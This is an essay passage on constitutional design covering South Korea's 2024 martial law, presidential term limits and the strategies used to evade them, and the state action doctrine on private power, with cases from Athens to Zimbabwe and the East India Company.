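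Officials who get an illegal order also have to guess what their colleagues will do. If everyone else obeys, the ruler will probably survive and punish whoever refused. If most of them delay, he may fall, and the next government may punish those who obeyed. Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn argue that a law helps if every official knows it and knows that the others know it, because each can then expect the rest to delay too. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) point out in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that a law-abiding successor will not enforce unlawful acts, so an officer who helps with a coup may never get the promotion the ruler promised. These arguments assume that the ruler needs people, which might not be true if AI systems could replace soldiers and officials.

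### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition parties, which held a majority in the National Assembly, of paralysing his government and sympathising with North Korea. The constitution permits martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and only after the Cabinet has deliberated. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon summoned 11 Cabinet members, several of whom later testified that he had simply announced his decision, and that he notified nine others too late or not at all.

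The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so 151 of the 300 had to meet and vote to end it. A military decree banned all political activity. Police closed the gates, and special forces landed by helicopter and broke in through the windows. Legislators climbed over the fence, while their staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Thousands of citizens gathered outside. The soldiers did not open fire. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving the order. At about one in the morning, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. The Cabinet lifted it before dawn,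 about six hours after it began.

Removing Yoon took four months. The first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because nearly all of his party's members stayed away. A week later 204 members voted for it, four more than necessary. In early January his security service stopped investigators from arresting him, but when the investigators returned on the 15th, most of the guards did not resist. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly against martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly.

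On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges reasoned that trying to paralyse the Assembly by force amounted to subverting the constitution (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). They gave his former defence minister 30 years and the former national police chief 12, and acquitted two officials for lack of evidence. Yoon says he only wanted to warn the opposition against abusing its legislative power. The special counsel asked for the death penalty again on appeal in October. The law allows only death or life imprisonment for the leader of an insurrection (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The conviction is not yet final, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law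 case*, 2026). In July 2026 Yoon's separate seven-year sentence became final, for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using the security service to resist arrest.

Much of this fits the theory. The constitution gave legislators, soldiers and citizens the same simple test of whether 151 members had voted. According to the court's findings, Yoon had also ordered the arrest of both his own party's leader and the opposition's. This gave both sides a reason to resist, a mistake that leaders in the laboratory learned to avoid. Officers also had a precedent to consider. Hindustan Times' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol gets life sentence* notes that Chun Doo-hwan, a general who seized power after a coup in 1979, was later sentenced to death but eventually pardoned.

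But police closed the gates, and soldiers broke into the building. If the soldiers had arrived an hour earlier, or Kwak had carried out the order he described, there might have been no vote. Soldiers' reluctance can save a constitution, as it did here, but the designers of a constitution can hardly count on it.

### Whether law adds anything to politics

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that politics and public opinion restrain modern presidents, and that legal limits do little. In a crisis, only the executive has the information and speed to act. Congress then approves most of what the president wants, judges avoid confronting him until the danger has passed, and the statutes meant to limit him contain broad exceptions. But he still needs votes, money and allies, and people who distrust him will withhold them. Even a well-meaning president may therefore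 limit himself to win trust, for example by giving members of the other party important posts.

South Korea's resistance to martial law may have depended partly on President Yoon's unpopularity. The political scientist Park Won-ho told Hindustan Times that perhaps 70 per cent or more of the public thought martial law was wrong. If Yoon had been much more popular, fewer people might have come out to protect the Assembly, and soldiers might have obeyed more readily, though a single case can't establish whether constitutional limits generally depend on a ruler's unpopularity.

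Still, Posner and Vermeule draw too sharp a line between law and opinion. Weingast would agree that people, not texts, stop a ruler. The dispute is about whether a legal rule changes what people do, and in Seoul it probably did. The legislators had less than three hours, too little time for polls or elections to matter. They ran to one building because the constitution made their votes there decisive. Without that rule, they might have protested in different places or waited to see what others did.

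Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), which combines global statistics with survey experiments and case studies, found that writing a right into a constitution does not generally make a government respect it. Bans on torture and guarantees of free speech made little difference on average. But governments tended to show more respect for the rights to practise a religion, join a union and form a political party when the constitution protected them.

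Chilton and Versteeg argue that the difference depends on who would have to resist a violation. People exercise the better-protected rights through churches, unions and parties, which already have leaders, money and a way to reach their members. A union can call a strike on the day the government bans it. Victims of torture are often isolated and may not know of one another, so each is in the position of the peasant with 999 silent neighbours.

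These findings support half of Posner and Vermeule's argument, since a right on paper did little unless violating it would hurt the government politically. They count against the other half, because organized groups seem to do better with a constitutional right than without one. The statistics can't fully rule out that countries with strong unions are also more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg compare even the better-protected rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it.

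Designers could try to give the weaker rights an organized defender. A ban on torture might hold better if the constitution also let an association of lawyers or doctors visit any prison without notice and publish what it found. The association's members would then have a right of their own to defend, and they would notice at once if a guard violated it by turning them away.

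## Rotation in office, term limits and their evasion

Term limits are the modern form of rotation in office, the rule that offices pass regularly to new holders. They are among the easiest constitutional limits to police, because anyone can count how long a president has served. Rulers still evade them often. Since 2000, about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term have tried to stay, always by means they could present as legal.

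### What a term limit adds to elections

Elections remove rulers whom voters dislike, but a term limit also removes a ruler who is still popular, before he can fill every other important office with people who owe him their jobs. Suppose a court has nine judges who each serve 18 years, so that one seat falls vacant every two years. A president who serves two four-year terms appoints four of the nine. If he stays for a third term, he appoints a fifth, and so a majority, halfway through it, without breaking any rule about courts. The same happens with election commissioners, prosecutors and generals.

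Franklin Roosevelt, the only American president to serve more than two terms, appointed no Supreme Court justices in his first term. By early 1943, in his third, he had appointed seven of the nine sitting justices and promoted another to chief justice.

Voters can still dismiss a long-serving president, but the contest becomes less equal. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* that challengers can't match his fame and prestige. They add that term limits can make even autocracies more stable, because politicians who expect a turn in power have a reason to work their way up, while those who see no end to the ruler's tenure may plot a coup.

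### Rotation in Athens, Rome and Florence

Democratic Athens chose most of its officials by lot for one-year terms. A citizen could not hold the same civil office again, except that he could serve twice on the Council of 500. This limit did not apply to military posts. Athenians elected their ten generals and could re-elect them indefinitely, presumably because an inexperienced general could lose a war. Pericles was general for about fifteen years in a row and dominated the city from that post. He still had to stand for election every year, and in 430 BC the Athenians removed and fined him, then elected him again soon afterwards.

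Rome's consuls also served for a year. According to Roman tradition, a law of 342 BC required a man to wait ten years before holding the same office again. Romans set such rules aside when they were frightened. They elected Marius consul five years running from 104 BC because Germanic tribes were threatening Italy. The senate also began to extend consuls' commands, at first so that one consul could finish a siege. Machiavelli thought that these extensions eventually led Rome to lose its liberty, because fewer men gained experience of command and armies grew attached to one general.

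Florence took rotation furthest. Its eight priors and chief magistrate served for only two months and then had to wait years before serving again. Their names were drawn from bags. Cosimo de' Medici nevertheless dominated the city for thirty years from 1434, mainly because his allies controlled which names went into the bags. He was chief magistrate for only six months of that time. Rotation limited his time in office but not his influence over those who held it. The short terms also made it hard to keep to a policy, and in 1502 the Florentines gave their chief magistrate life tenure.

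The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, allowed a delegate to sit in Congress for no more than three years in any six, so James Madison had to leave in 1783. The Constitution of 1787 dropped the rule and set no limit on presidents, which Thomas Jefferson considered one of its biggest defects.

### Hamilton's objections

At the constitutional convention, Hamilton had proposed a president who would serve for life unless he misbehaved. In *Federalist* No. 72, published in March 1788, he argued against limiting the number of terms.

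He argued first that a greedy president who has to leave anyway will take what he can while he can, and that one who wants fame won't begin a long project that a successor would finish. There is good evidence for the point about greed. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of Brazilian towns to show that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less than mayors who couldn't.

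A term limit adds less corruption than that figure suggests, because it affects only the last term. If a mayor takes 73 in a first term and 100 in a final one, the average is 86.5, about 18 per cent more than if every mayor could always run again. Even that estimate assumes that a mayor in a fifth term fears the voters as much as one in a first term. If long tenure lets him control the newspapers and the vote count, he may take 100 every term. A ruler in a final term may still care about his reputation or his party's chances, and he is freer to do things that are necessary but unpopular.

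Hamilton also thought it foolish to discard a president just when he had learned the job. Losing that experience does matter, but Machiavelli's point about generals is a fair reply, since a country that changes its rulers regularly will have more people who know how to govern. Permanent officials and former presidents can also pass on some of what they know.

Emergencies are a harder problem for term limits. Hamilton warned that a limit might force a change of leader at the start of a war. If the present American limit had existed in 1940, Roosevelt would have had to leave office in January 1941, while Germany occupied much of Europe. A constitution could make an exception for emergencies, but that would give a bad ruler a reason to declare or prolong one.

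Finally, Hamilton imagined half a dozen former presidents wandering among the people "like discontented ghosts", longing for an office they could never hold again. Most American ex-presidents have caused less trouble than that. Theodore Roosevelt, who caused the most, was under no legal limit when he ran again in 1912 and split his party. A more serious, related worry of Hamilton's was that an ambitious man about to lose power forever would be strongly tempted to take great risks to keep it. Removing the limit would remove that temptation, but only by allowing him to stay in office.

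### Lifetime and consecutive limits

George Washington left after two terms, and his successors followed his example until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, turned the custom into law. Nobody can win a presidential election more than twice, and anyone who has served more than two years of another president's term can win only once. Other constitutions bar only consecutive terms, so a former president can return after a break.

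Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that the American model of a lifetime two-term limit may not be the best for protecting democracy, because a president who can hope to come back is more likely to leave on time, and rivals can grow stronger while he is away. Chile fits this argument well. Its constitution bars consecutive terms, and Michelle Bachelet and Sebastián Piñera alternated in office from 2006 to 2022, each leaving on schedule.

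A stricter ban on reelection can also give former presidents a reason to help the current one remove it. Paraguay limits presidents to one term in a lifetime. In 2017 President Horacio Cartes tried to change this with support from an opposition party led by former president Fernando Lugo, who also wanted to run again.

A limit on consecutive terms can fail, as it did in Russia. Vladimir Putin stepped down as president in 2008 after two terms, became prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev and returned to the presidency in 2012. He had kept his hold on power throughout, so his rivals did not grow stronger. In 2020 he had the constitution changed so that his earlier terms no longer counted. A break in tenure helps only if the successor is independent, and a designer can't be sure of that in advance. The lifetime ban is safer against a ruler like Putin, although he might well have evaded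 that too.

### Limits as defaults

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, suggest treating a term limit as a default rule that applies unless enough people choose to set it aside. The usual democratic objection to term limits is that they stop voters from keeping a leader they want. That objection is much weaker if a ruler with very strong support can have the constitution amended, because the limit then only raises the amount of support he needs to stay in office.

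New York City's term limit worked somewhat like a default, because the city council could change it without a public vote. In 2008 the council changed the two-term limit so that Mayor Michael Bloomberg could run again. He won a third term the following year in a close race, and in 2010 voters restored the old limit.

Genuine support is much harder to measure in a country where opposing the president is dangerous, so a term limit that strong support can override protects people less from a ruler they fear. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions in 2015 for Paul Kagame to stay in office, and 98.9 per cent then voted in a referendum for the constitutional change allowing it. Versteeg and colleagues call him highly popular but note that people in such countries often hide their real opinions.

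Repeated evasion of term limits may also weaken later limits. Elkins (2021) argues in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle* that when rulers evade a limit by revising or replacing the constitution, the constitution becomes less stable and therefore easier for later rulers to disobey.

Ginsburg and colleagues concluded from historical data that rulers in established democracies observe term limits remarkably often, and they found no evidence that the limits help destroy democracies. They also considered alternatives, including different term lengths, weaker presidential powers, rewards for retiring, and handicaps for incumbents, such as requiring 60 per cent of the vote to win a third term. They thought none would fully replace a term limit, partly because a limit is so clear.

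### Sixty attempts to stay

Earlier surveys counted only the rulers who managed to stay past their term limits, but Versteeg and colleagues also looked for those who tried and failed. They examined every country that had a presidential term limit at any time since 2000, except a few very small or unusual ones. In each country, they followed what happened as each leader's last permitted term ran out, up to August 2018. They found 234 cases in 106 countries. A leader who extended his time and then reached the new limit, such as Álvaro Uribe of Colombia, counts as two cases.

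Versteeg and colleagues found 60 attempts to evade a term limit, including six meant to benefit a former or future president instead of the current one. Dixon and Landau use the resulting share, about a quarter of the 234 cases. Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay. The two shares presumably differ because the 234 cases include leaders who died, resigned or lost an election first. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried to stay.

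About two thirds of the attempts succeeded. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. All of the leaders were men. None of them openly ignored the constitution, although at least nine rulers had done so between 1870 and 1993. The table gives the main strategy in each attempt.

| Strategy | How the leader stays in power | Times used as the main strategy | Times used as a second strategy | Attempts that succeeded |
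|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | He changes or removes the limit | 40 | 0 | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Blank slate | A new constitution restarts the count of his terms | 5 | 3 | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Courts | Judges interpret the limit away | 6 | 4 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Placeholder | An ally takes the office and he keeps control | 6 | 1 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Delay | He postpones the election | 3 | 1 | 3 of 3 (100%) |
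| Total | | 60 | 9 | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Nine leaders combined two strategies, so the 60 attempts involved 69 uses of a strategy. The shares that Versteeg and colleagues publish therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, with 66 per cent of attempts involving amendment and 44 per cent involving something else. Some of their percentages don't match their counts, so the table uses the counts. They round the success rate for amendment to 60 per cent and in one place give the rate for delay as two thirds.

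All 16 leaders who tried to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. These rates do not show which strategy would work best for a given ruler, because rulers choose the one that suits them. A president strong enough to abolish the limit will usually do so, and one who asks for a single extra term may already doubt his support. The perfect record for abolition also depends on how Malawi is classified, because Bakili Muluzi's first proposal to abolish the limit there failed by three votes.

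Other ways of evading term limits need the right circumstances. Omar al-Bashir had ruled Sudan since 1989, but new constitutions in 1998 and 2005 each allowed a president two five-year terms, and his earlier years in office did not count toward the limit. In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos put off elections for about ten years after a civil war and then used a new constitution to restart the count of his terms.

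Placeholders often fail because they may not take orders for long once in office. Relatives seem more reliable, but choosing one can provoke a backlash. Robert Mugabe's plan for his wife to follow him as president of Zimbabwe turned his own party against him and led to his removal in 2017. Guatemala bans the president's close relatives from running, so in 2011 President Álvaro Colom and his wife, Sandra Torres, divorced. The Supreme Court barred her anyway because the divorce was plainly meant to avoid the ban.

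### Courts and crowds

Of the 15 failed amendments, 12 failed because of popular resistance, two because the president's own party turned against him and one because of a court. Courts helped presidents evade term limits more often than they hindered them, playing some part in about 30 per cent of the successful attempts. In Bolivia, the constitutional court ruled in 2013 that Evo Morales's first term did not count because it began under an earlier constitution. In a 2016 referendum, voters refused to let him run for a fourth term, but the court ruled the following year that the limit violated his human rights. He ran in 2019 and resigned after a disputed result, mass protests and a call from the head of the army to step down.

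Colombia's court did stop an amendment. Uribe had already won one constitutional change that let him serve a second term. In 2010 the judges struck down a planned referendum on allowing a third, partly because they thought so great a change would replace the constitution rather than amend it. They had noted that a third term would upset the checks on how many officials one president could appoint. Uribe obeyed the ruling and left office, although he was very popular; one earlier report put his approval at 90 per cent.

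Niger's constitutional court similarly ruled in 2009 that President Mamadou Tandja could not hold a referendum on staying in office, because the constitution barred any change to the term limit. But he dismissed the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway. Protests, strikes and cuts in foreign aid followed, and soldiers overthrew him in February 2010.

In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters stopped Blaise Compaoré from extending his 27 years in power. He seemed to have enough votes in parliament, but several allies had left him, tens of thousands of people marched, and some of them set fire to the parliament building. The army then forced him out. In Malawi, Muluzi followed his narrow defeat with a more modest request for one extra term. The term limit had given churches, students, business leaders and foreign donors a shared grievance, and he gave up in 2003 after they opposed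 the request.

Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents would do better to build broad movements than to rely on judges. This advice seems sound once an attempt to evade term limits is under way. But a president who expects independent judges to stop him may never try, and a survey of attempts can't measure that effect. The claim that only Colombia's court stopped an attempt is also too strong. Guatemala's court barred Torres, and among the leaders who relied mainly on courts, the only one to fail was stopped by a regional court.

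Resistance carries risks that a court ruling does not. A protester died in Paraguay before Cartes withdrew his plan, and soldiers who remove an overstaying president may decide to stay themselves. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies counts 14 African countries whose leaders have held power for more than two terms after evading limits. It counts another eight where coups have suspended or disrupted the constitution since 2015, and the soldiers have shown no commitment to giving up power in any of them.

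### El Salvador and Zimbabwe

Recent attempts to evade term limits have used several strategies at once. El Salvador's constitution barred a president from serving consecutive terms. In 2021 the legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won easily in 2024. His party also changed the rule that two successive legislatures, separated by an election, had to approve any amendment. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3, without a referendum, to allow unlimited re-election and extend the presidential term from five years to six. The amendment also shortened Bukele's current term so that he can seek another in 2027.

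Zimbabwe had tried to prevent this kind of change. Its 2013 constitution allowed presidents two terms, and under section 328 an amendment extending a term could not benefit anyone already in office. Changing section 328 required a referendum. According to RFI's *Zimbabwe's Ruling Party Accused of Hollowing Out Parliamentary Oversight* (2026), President Emmerson Mnangagwa promised in a 2018 television interview not to go beyond a second term. In 2026 his government introduced a bill to lengthen presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven, which would keep him in office until 2030 instead of 2028.

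The justice minister argued that the bill needed no referendum because it adjusted "election cycles" and not term limits. Hofisi (2026), in *Executive Consolidation by Constitutional Disruption*, points out that the bill expressly overrode the rule in section 328, which would have been unnecessary if the rule didn't apply.

The National Assembly passed the bill on 18 June 2026 by 216 votes to 42. Within a week the Senate passed it by 75 to 4, with 54 votes needed. The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa's term* (2026) reports that the ruling party, ZANU-PF, had 33 senators, and that 18 traditional leaders and two representatives of people with disabilities usually voted with it, which left it one vote short. The other votes came from the opposition. A politician named Sengezo Tshabangu had taken over the opposition's party structures with help from ZANU-PF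 and the courts, removed more than 20 of its legislators and filled some of the vacancies with his own supporters.

Mnangagwa signed the bill into law on 7 July. Daily Sabah's *Zimbabwe's Mnangagwa signs controversial law extending rule to 2030* (2026) reports that parliament will also choose future presidents, and that legal experts question whether the extension can apply to Mnangagwa without a referendum. The legislators who approved the bill also extended their own terms by two years. Without a referendum, the government's opponents had no campaign to unite around.

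How legislatures vote on constitutional amendments may affect whether attempts to evade term limits succeed. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) studies states that became democracies from the 1970s onwards, comparing those where the two chambers vote together on amendments with those where they vote separately. In 2009, for example, members of the Philippine House of Representatives wanted a joint vote on constitutional changes that many observers thought would help President Gloria Arroyo stay in office. The House had 278 members and the Senate 23, so the Senate would have had almost no say. Separate votes protect a term limit only if the smaller chamber is independent, which Zimbabwe's Senate was not.

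### Trump and the Twenty-Second Amendment

Donald Trump, who won the presidency in 2016 and 2024, has often suggested that he might serve a third term. In August 2026 he told reporters that he would love to run again but that "the law is very strong", according to Rediff. Free Press Journal's *I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance* (2026) reported on 2 November that he had repeated the point on a podcast, saying that "the language is very exacting".

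Mnangagwa's promise is a reason not to rely on such statements alone. The amendment's wording also leaves room for argument, since it stops a person from being elected president more than twice but does not mention serving. The Bulwark describes a theory from a 1999 article by Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant, in which a two-term president runs for vice-president and the new president then steps aside. This would resemble the arrangement between Putin and Medvedev. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from the vice-presidency, but lawyers disagree about whether someone who merely can't be elected president is ineligible. A weaker proposed loophole is that the amendment allows a third term if the first two were not consecutive, which Vyas's *No Third Term* rejects based on the amendment's history.

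The difficulty of amending the United States Constitution protects term limits better than any president's word. An amendment needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and then 38 of the 50 states. Pew Research Center (2026) ranks it as the second hardest to amend among the constitutions of 101 democracies.

### Making a term limit hold

A ruler nearing the end of his term has to decide whether trying to stay is worth the risk. Suppose that staying is worth 100 to him, a failed attempt costs him 50, and leaving on time is worth *x*. If *s* is the chance of success, he gains by trying when

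100*s* − 50(1 − *s*) > *x*.

If a comfortable retirement makes leaving office worth 20 to a ruler, he should try to evade the term limit only if his chance of success is above about 47 per cent. If he expects prison, so that leaving is worth −30, a 14 per cent chance is enough. Constitutional designers can therefore deter him by making success less likely or less rewarding, or by making leaving more attractive.

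Entrenching a term limit makes evasion less likely to succeed, but it doesn't stop a ruler from replacing the whole constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution made its term limit unamendable, but President Kais Saied replaced that constitution in 2022, although the new one also allowed only two terms. Ecuador's Rafael Correa lacked the votes to amend the constitution in the legislature, so he used a referendum to set up an assembly that wrote a new one. A constitution that protects its term limit should therefore also regulate its own replacement.

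Entrenchment can also protect a constitution that lacks term limits. Amending Togo's constitution required a four-fifths majority in the legislature, or a two-thirds majority and a referendum, which made it harder for reformers to restore term limits. In the United States, 87 per cent of adults surveyed in 2023 favoured term limits for members of Congress, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that these require a constitutional amendment.

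Harsh penalties for trying to change term limits are riskier still. Honduras's constitution removed from office anyone who even proposed changing the one-term limit, and this penalty helped cause a coup in 2009. Soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country because opponents suspected that a referendum he had planned would lead to his re-election. Zelaya said he could not have benefited, because voters would have chosen his successor on the same day as any vote on a new constitution. The Supreme Court abolished the limit anyway less than six years after the coup.

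A better approach is to allow changes to the limit but not apply them to the person in office. Ginsburg and colleagues mention Bolivia's constitution of 1880, which applied changes in the presidential term only to later presidents. South Korea's current constitution has a similar rule. Many South Koreans think a single five-year term is too short, and they can debate a longer one without wondering whether the president only wants to stay in office. The rule removes a bad ruler's motive for changing the limit and leaves honest reformers free to change it. Zimbabwe shows that someone still has to enforce the rule. Its legislators were poorly placed to do so because the bill that extended the president's term also extended theirs. A designer should therefore prevent sitting legislators from benefiting from such extensions too. The United States has a similar rule for congressional pay, under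 which a rise can't take effect until after the next election.

Safe-exit provisions address a ruler's fear of what will happen to him after he leaves office. A state can provide a pension, a guard and protection from malicious lawsuits at little expense. The Ibrahim Prize, a private award for African leaders, goes only to those who left office when their terms ended. Immunity from prosecution for serious crimes is much more troubling, because it denies justice to victims and gives the next ruler reason to believe he can commit such crimes safely. It may still be worth offering to a ruler who could otherwise start a civil war, but a constitution that promised it to every president in advance would encourage abuse.

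A ruler also has to believe that his successors will keep the promise. In Angola, dos Santos retired in 2017 and was succeeded by João Lourenço, a minister from his own party. Within three years, the new government had prosecuted his son for corruption and Angolan courts had frozen his daughter's assets. Angolans had good reason to want those cases heard, but a president elsewhere who has stolen public money may conclude from them that he is safer staying in office.

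## Private power that constitutions do not bind

Florence's rules on rotation did little to restrain Cosimo de' Medici, because he didn't need an office to dominate the city. Most constitutions have the same gap, since they limit offices, and a person or firm can have great power over others without holding one. An employer can dismiss people, a landlord can evict them, and the owner of a social network can stop them from publishing there. Ordinary laws restrict this power in many ways, but constitutional rights mostly don't.

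### The state action doctrine

Under the state action doctrine in American law, most constitutional rights bind government and not private parties. Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's summary that the free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors".

The founding decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). In 1875 Congress had banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. One of the five cases arose when a San Francisco theatre refused a black customer a seat in the dress circle. The Court struck down the ban eight to one. Justice Joseph Bradley pointed to the words "No State shall" in the Fourteenth Amendment and concluded that Congress could use the amendment only to correct wrongs done by states. He thought a private person who used violence at the polls committed a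 crime but could not destroy anyone's right to vote, because the victim could presumably get redress from the state.

Bradley's argument works only if the state is stronger than the wrongdoer and willing to stop him, and many Southern states were not willing. In dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan argued that railways and inns served the public under public regulation and should therefore count as agents of the state. The Heritage Foundation notes that the decision is still good law. When Congress banned such discrimination again in 1964, it relied mainly on its power over interstate commerce.

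In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court did apply constitutional limits to a company. Gulf Shipbuilding owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including the streets, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to stop handing out religious literature on the sidewalk, and Alabama convicted her of trespass. The Court reversed the conviction because Chickasaw functioned like any other town and its residents needed the same freedoms as people elsewhere.

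*Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) concerned an agreement among homeowners in St Louis not to sell to black or Asian buyers. The Court held that the owners could make and voluntarily keep this agreement, but that a state court could not enforce it by taking a black family's house away, because a court's order is an act of the state.

The modern test comes from *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels had suspended two producers, who said it was punishing them for a film that criticized it. The Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, even though the city had chosen it to run the channels. A private party is bound only if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, if the government compels the act in question, or if the government acts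 jointly with it. Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) explains that a government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough. Very few functions qualify. The Court said that running elections or a company town does, but supplying electricity does not.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, is an exception to the doctrine that constitutional rights bind only government. Kelso and Kelso's *Individual Rights Protection Under the Constitution* identifies freedom from slavery as the only constitutional right that also binds private persons. Slaveholders were private persons, so a ban that applied only to states would have left them free to keep slaves wherever the law failed to stop them.

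### Where the doctrine is unstable

The reasoning in *Shelley* is hard to limit. If a court acts for the state when it enforces a racist agreement, it also seems to act for the state when it enforces a homeowner's decision to throw out a guest because of his religion. Courts have mostly avoided this result by declining to extend *Shelley*.

*Marsh* does not settle how much a company must own before its property counts as a town. FindLaw's *First Amendment State Action Doctrine* contrasts Chickasaw with the shopping centre in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), whose owner was allowed to expel picketers. Nobody lives in a shopping centre or depends on it for police, though it may be the only place in a suburb where people gather.

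The requirement that a function be traditional causes a deeper problem, because it excludes new kinds of power. No government had run a worldwide social network before companies did, so those companies fail the test however much people depend on them. *Social Media the Modern Public Forum* argues that platforms resemble company towns and should have the same duties.

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain posts and users. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform is speaking when it selects and arranges posts in a feed. A platform can therefore invoke free speech against a government, but its users have no such protection from the platform.

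### Germany and South Africa

Other countries apply some constitutional rights between private parties, a practice lawyers call horizontal effect. The leading German case began in 1950, when Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official speaking for himself, urged people to boycott a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies won a court order against Lüth under a private-law rule on intentional harm. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that basic rights express values that apply throughout the legal system, so judges must take free speech into account when they interpret private law.

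This effect is indirect, since Lüth's case was still argued under the civil code. In 2018 the same court applied the idea to private power when it ruled on a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums across Germany. The judges upheld the ban but said that anyone who opens such large events to the public needs an objective reason to exclude someone.

Under section 8 of South Africa's constitution, a right directly binds private persons and companies where it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held that a private trust that owned the land under a public school had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to education. The trust could eventually evict the school, but only after the court had considered where the children would go.

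Horizontal effect lets courts deal with a new private power without asking whether governments used to have it. But private parties have rights of their own, so a judge must weigh, for example, a landowner's right to property against pupils' right to education, and neither side can easily predict the result. This weighing also gives judges more power, so a designer who distrusts officials should want it to happen mainly where one private party has great power over another.

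### The East India Company

The East India Company governed more people than most kings. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and it traded for a century and a half before its army won control of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. By 1803, according to the historian William Dalrymple, the Company had about 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army.

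The East India Company taxed people who had no vote in London and little hope of suing there. Famine killed a large share of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, yet the governor, Warren Hastings, reported that tax collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768 because officials had kept them up by force.

Shareholders did not stop this either. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a man might buy the Company's stock mainly for the vote, which gave him a share in appointing the "plunderers" of India. Smith thought such a man would care little about the dividend and even less about whether Indians prospered.

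Parliament was slow to act. Many of its members owned East India Company shares, and the Company had agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767. Parliament got its chance to act when the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a loan.

| Year | What Parliament did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The Regulating Act banned officials from taking presents and gave the governor-general a council that could outvote him | Three of the four councillors opposed Hastings, and they fought for control for about two years |
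| 1784 | Pitt's India Act put political and military decisions under a government board | The Company still ran the administration and made most appointments |
| 1787 | The Commons impeached Hastings for abusing his power | The Lords acquitted him in 1795, after a seven-year trial |
| 1813 and 1833 | Two acts ended the Company's trading monopoly and then its trade | A private company remained whose main business was government |
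| 1858 | Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown | The transfer followed a rebellion by the Company's own Indian soldiers |

Company rule ended 93 years after the Company was granted the right to collect taxes. For most of that time, Bradley's assumption that a private wrongdoer faces a stronger state willing to intervene was wrong about Bengal. The British state eventually became strong enough, but it shared in the profits, and news of distant harm reached it late. When Company rule ended, it was replaced by another government that Indians could not remove.

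### Hale and Anderson on private government

Most firms have no army, so it is less obvious that the presumption of untrustworthiness should apply to them. The lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (1923) that owners have coercive power because the state lends it to them. A man must eat, but the law forbids him to take someone else's food or grow his own on someone else's land. If he owns nothing, he has to work for an owner, on terms the owner can largely set. Bradley had remarked in the *Civil Rights Cases* that property in land cannot exist without law, but he did not draw Hale's conclusion.

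Hale added that workers also coerce employers when they threaten to withhold their labour, and he did not think all coercion was wrong. His argument explains why *Shelley* is so hard to limit, since the state enforces every property right. But it can't be used to identify which private powers need limits, because the law supports a host who sends away a guest as much as it supports a factory owner.

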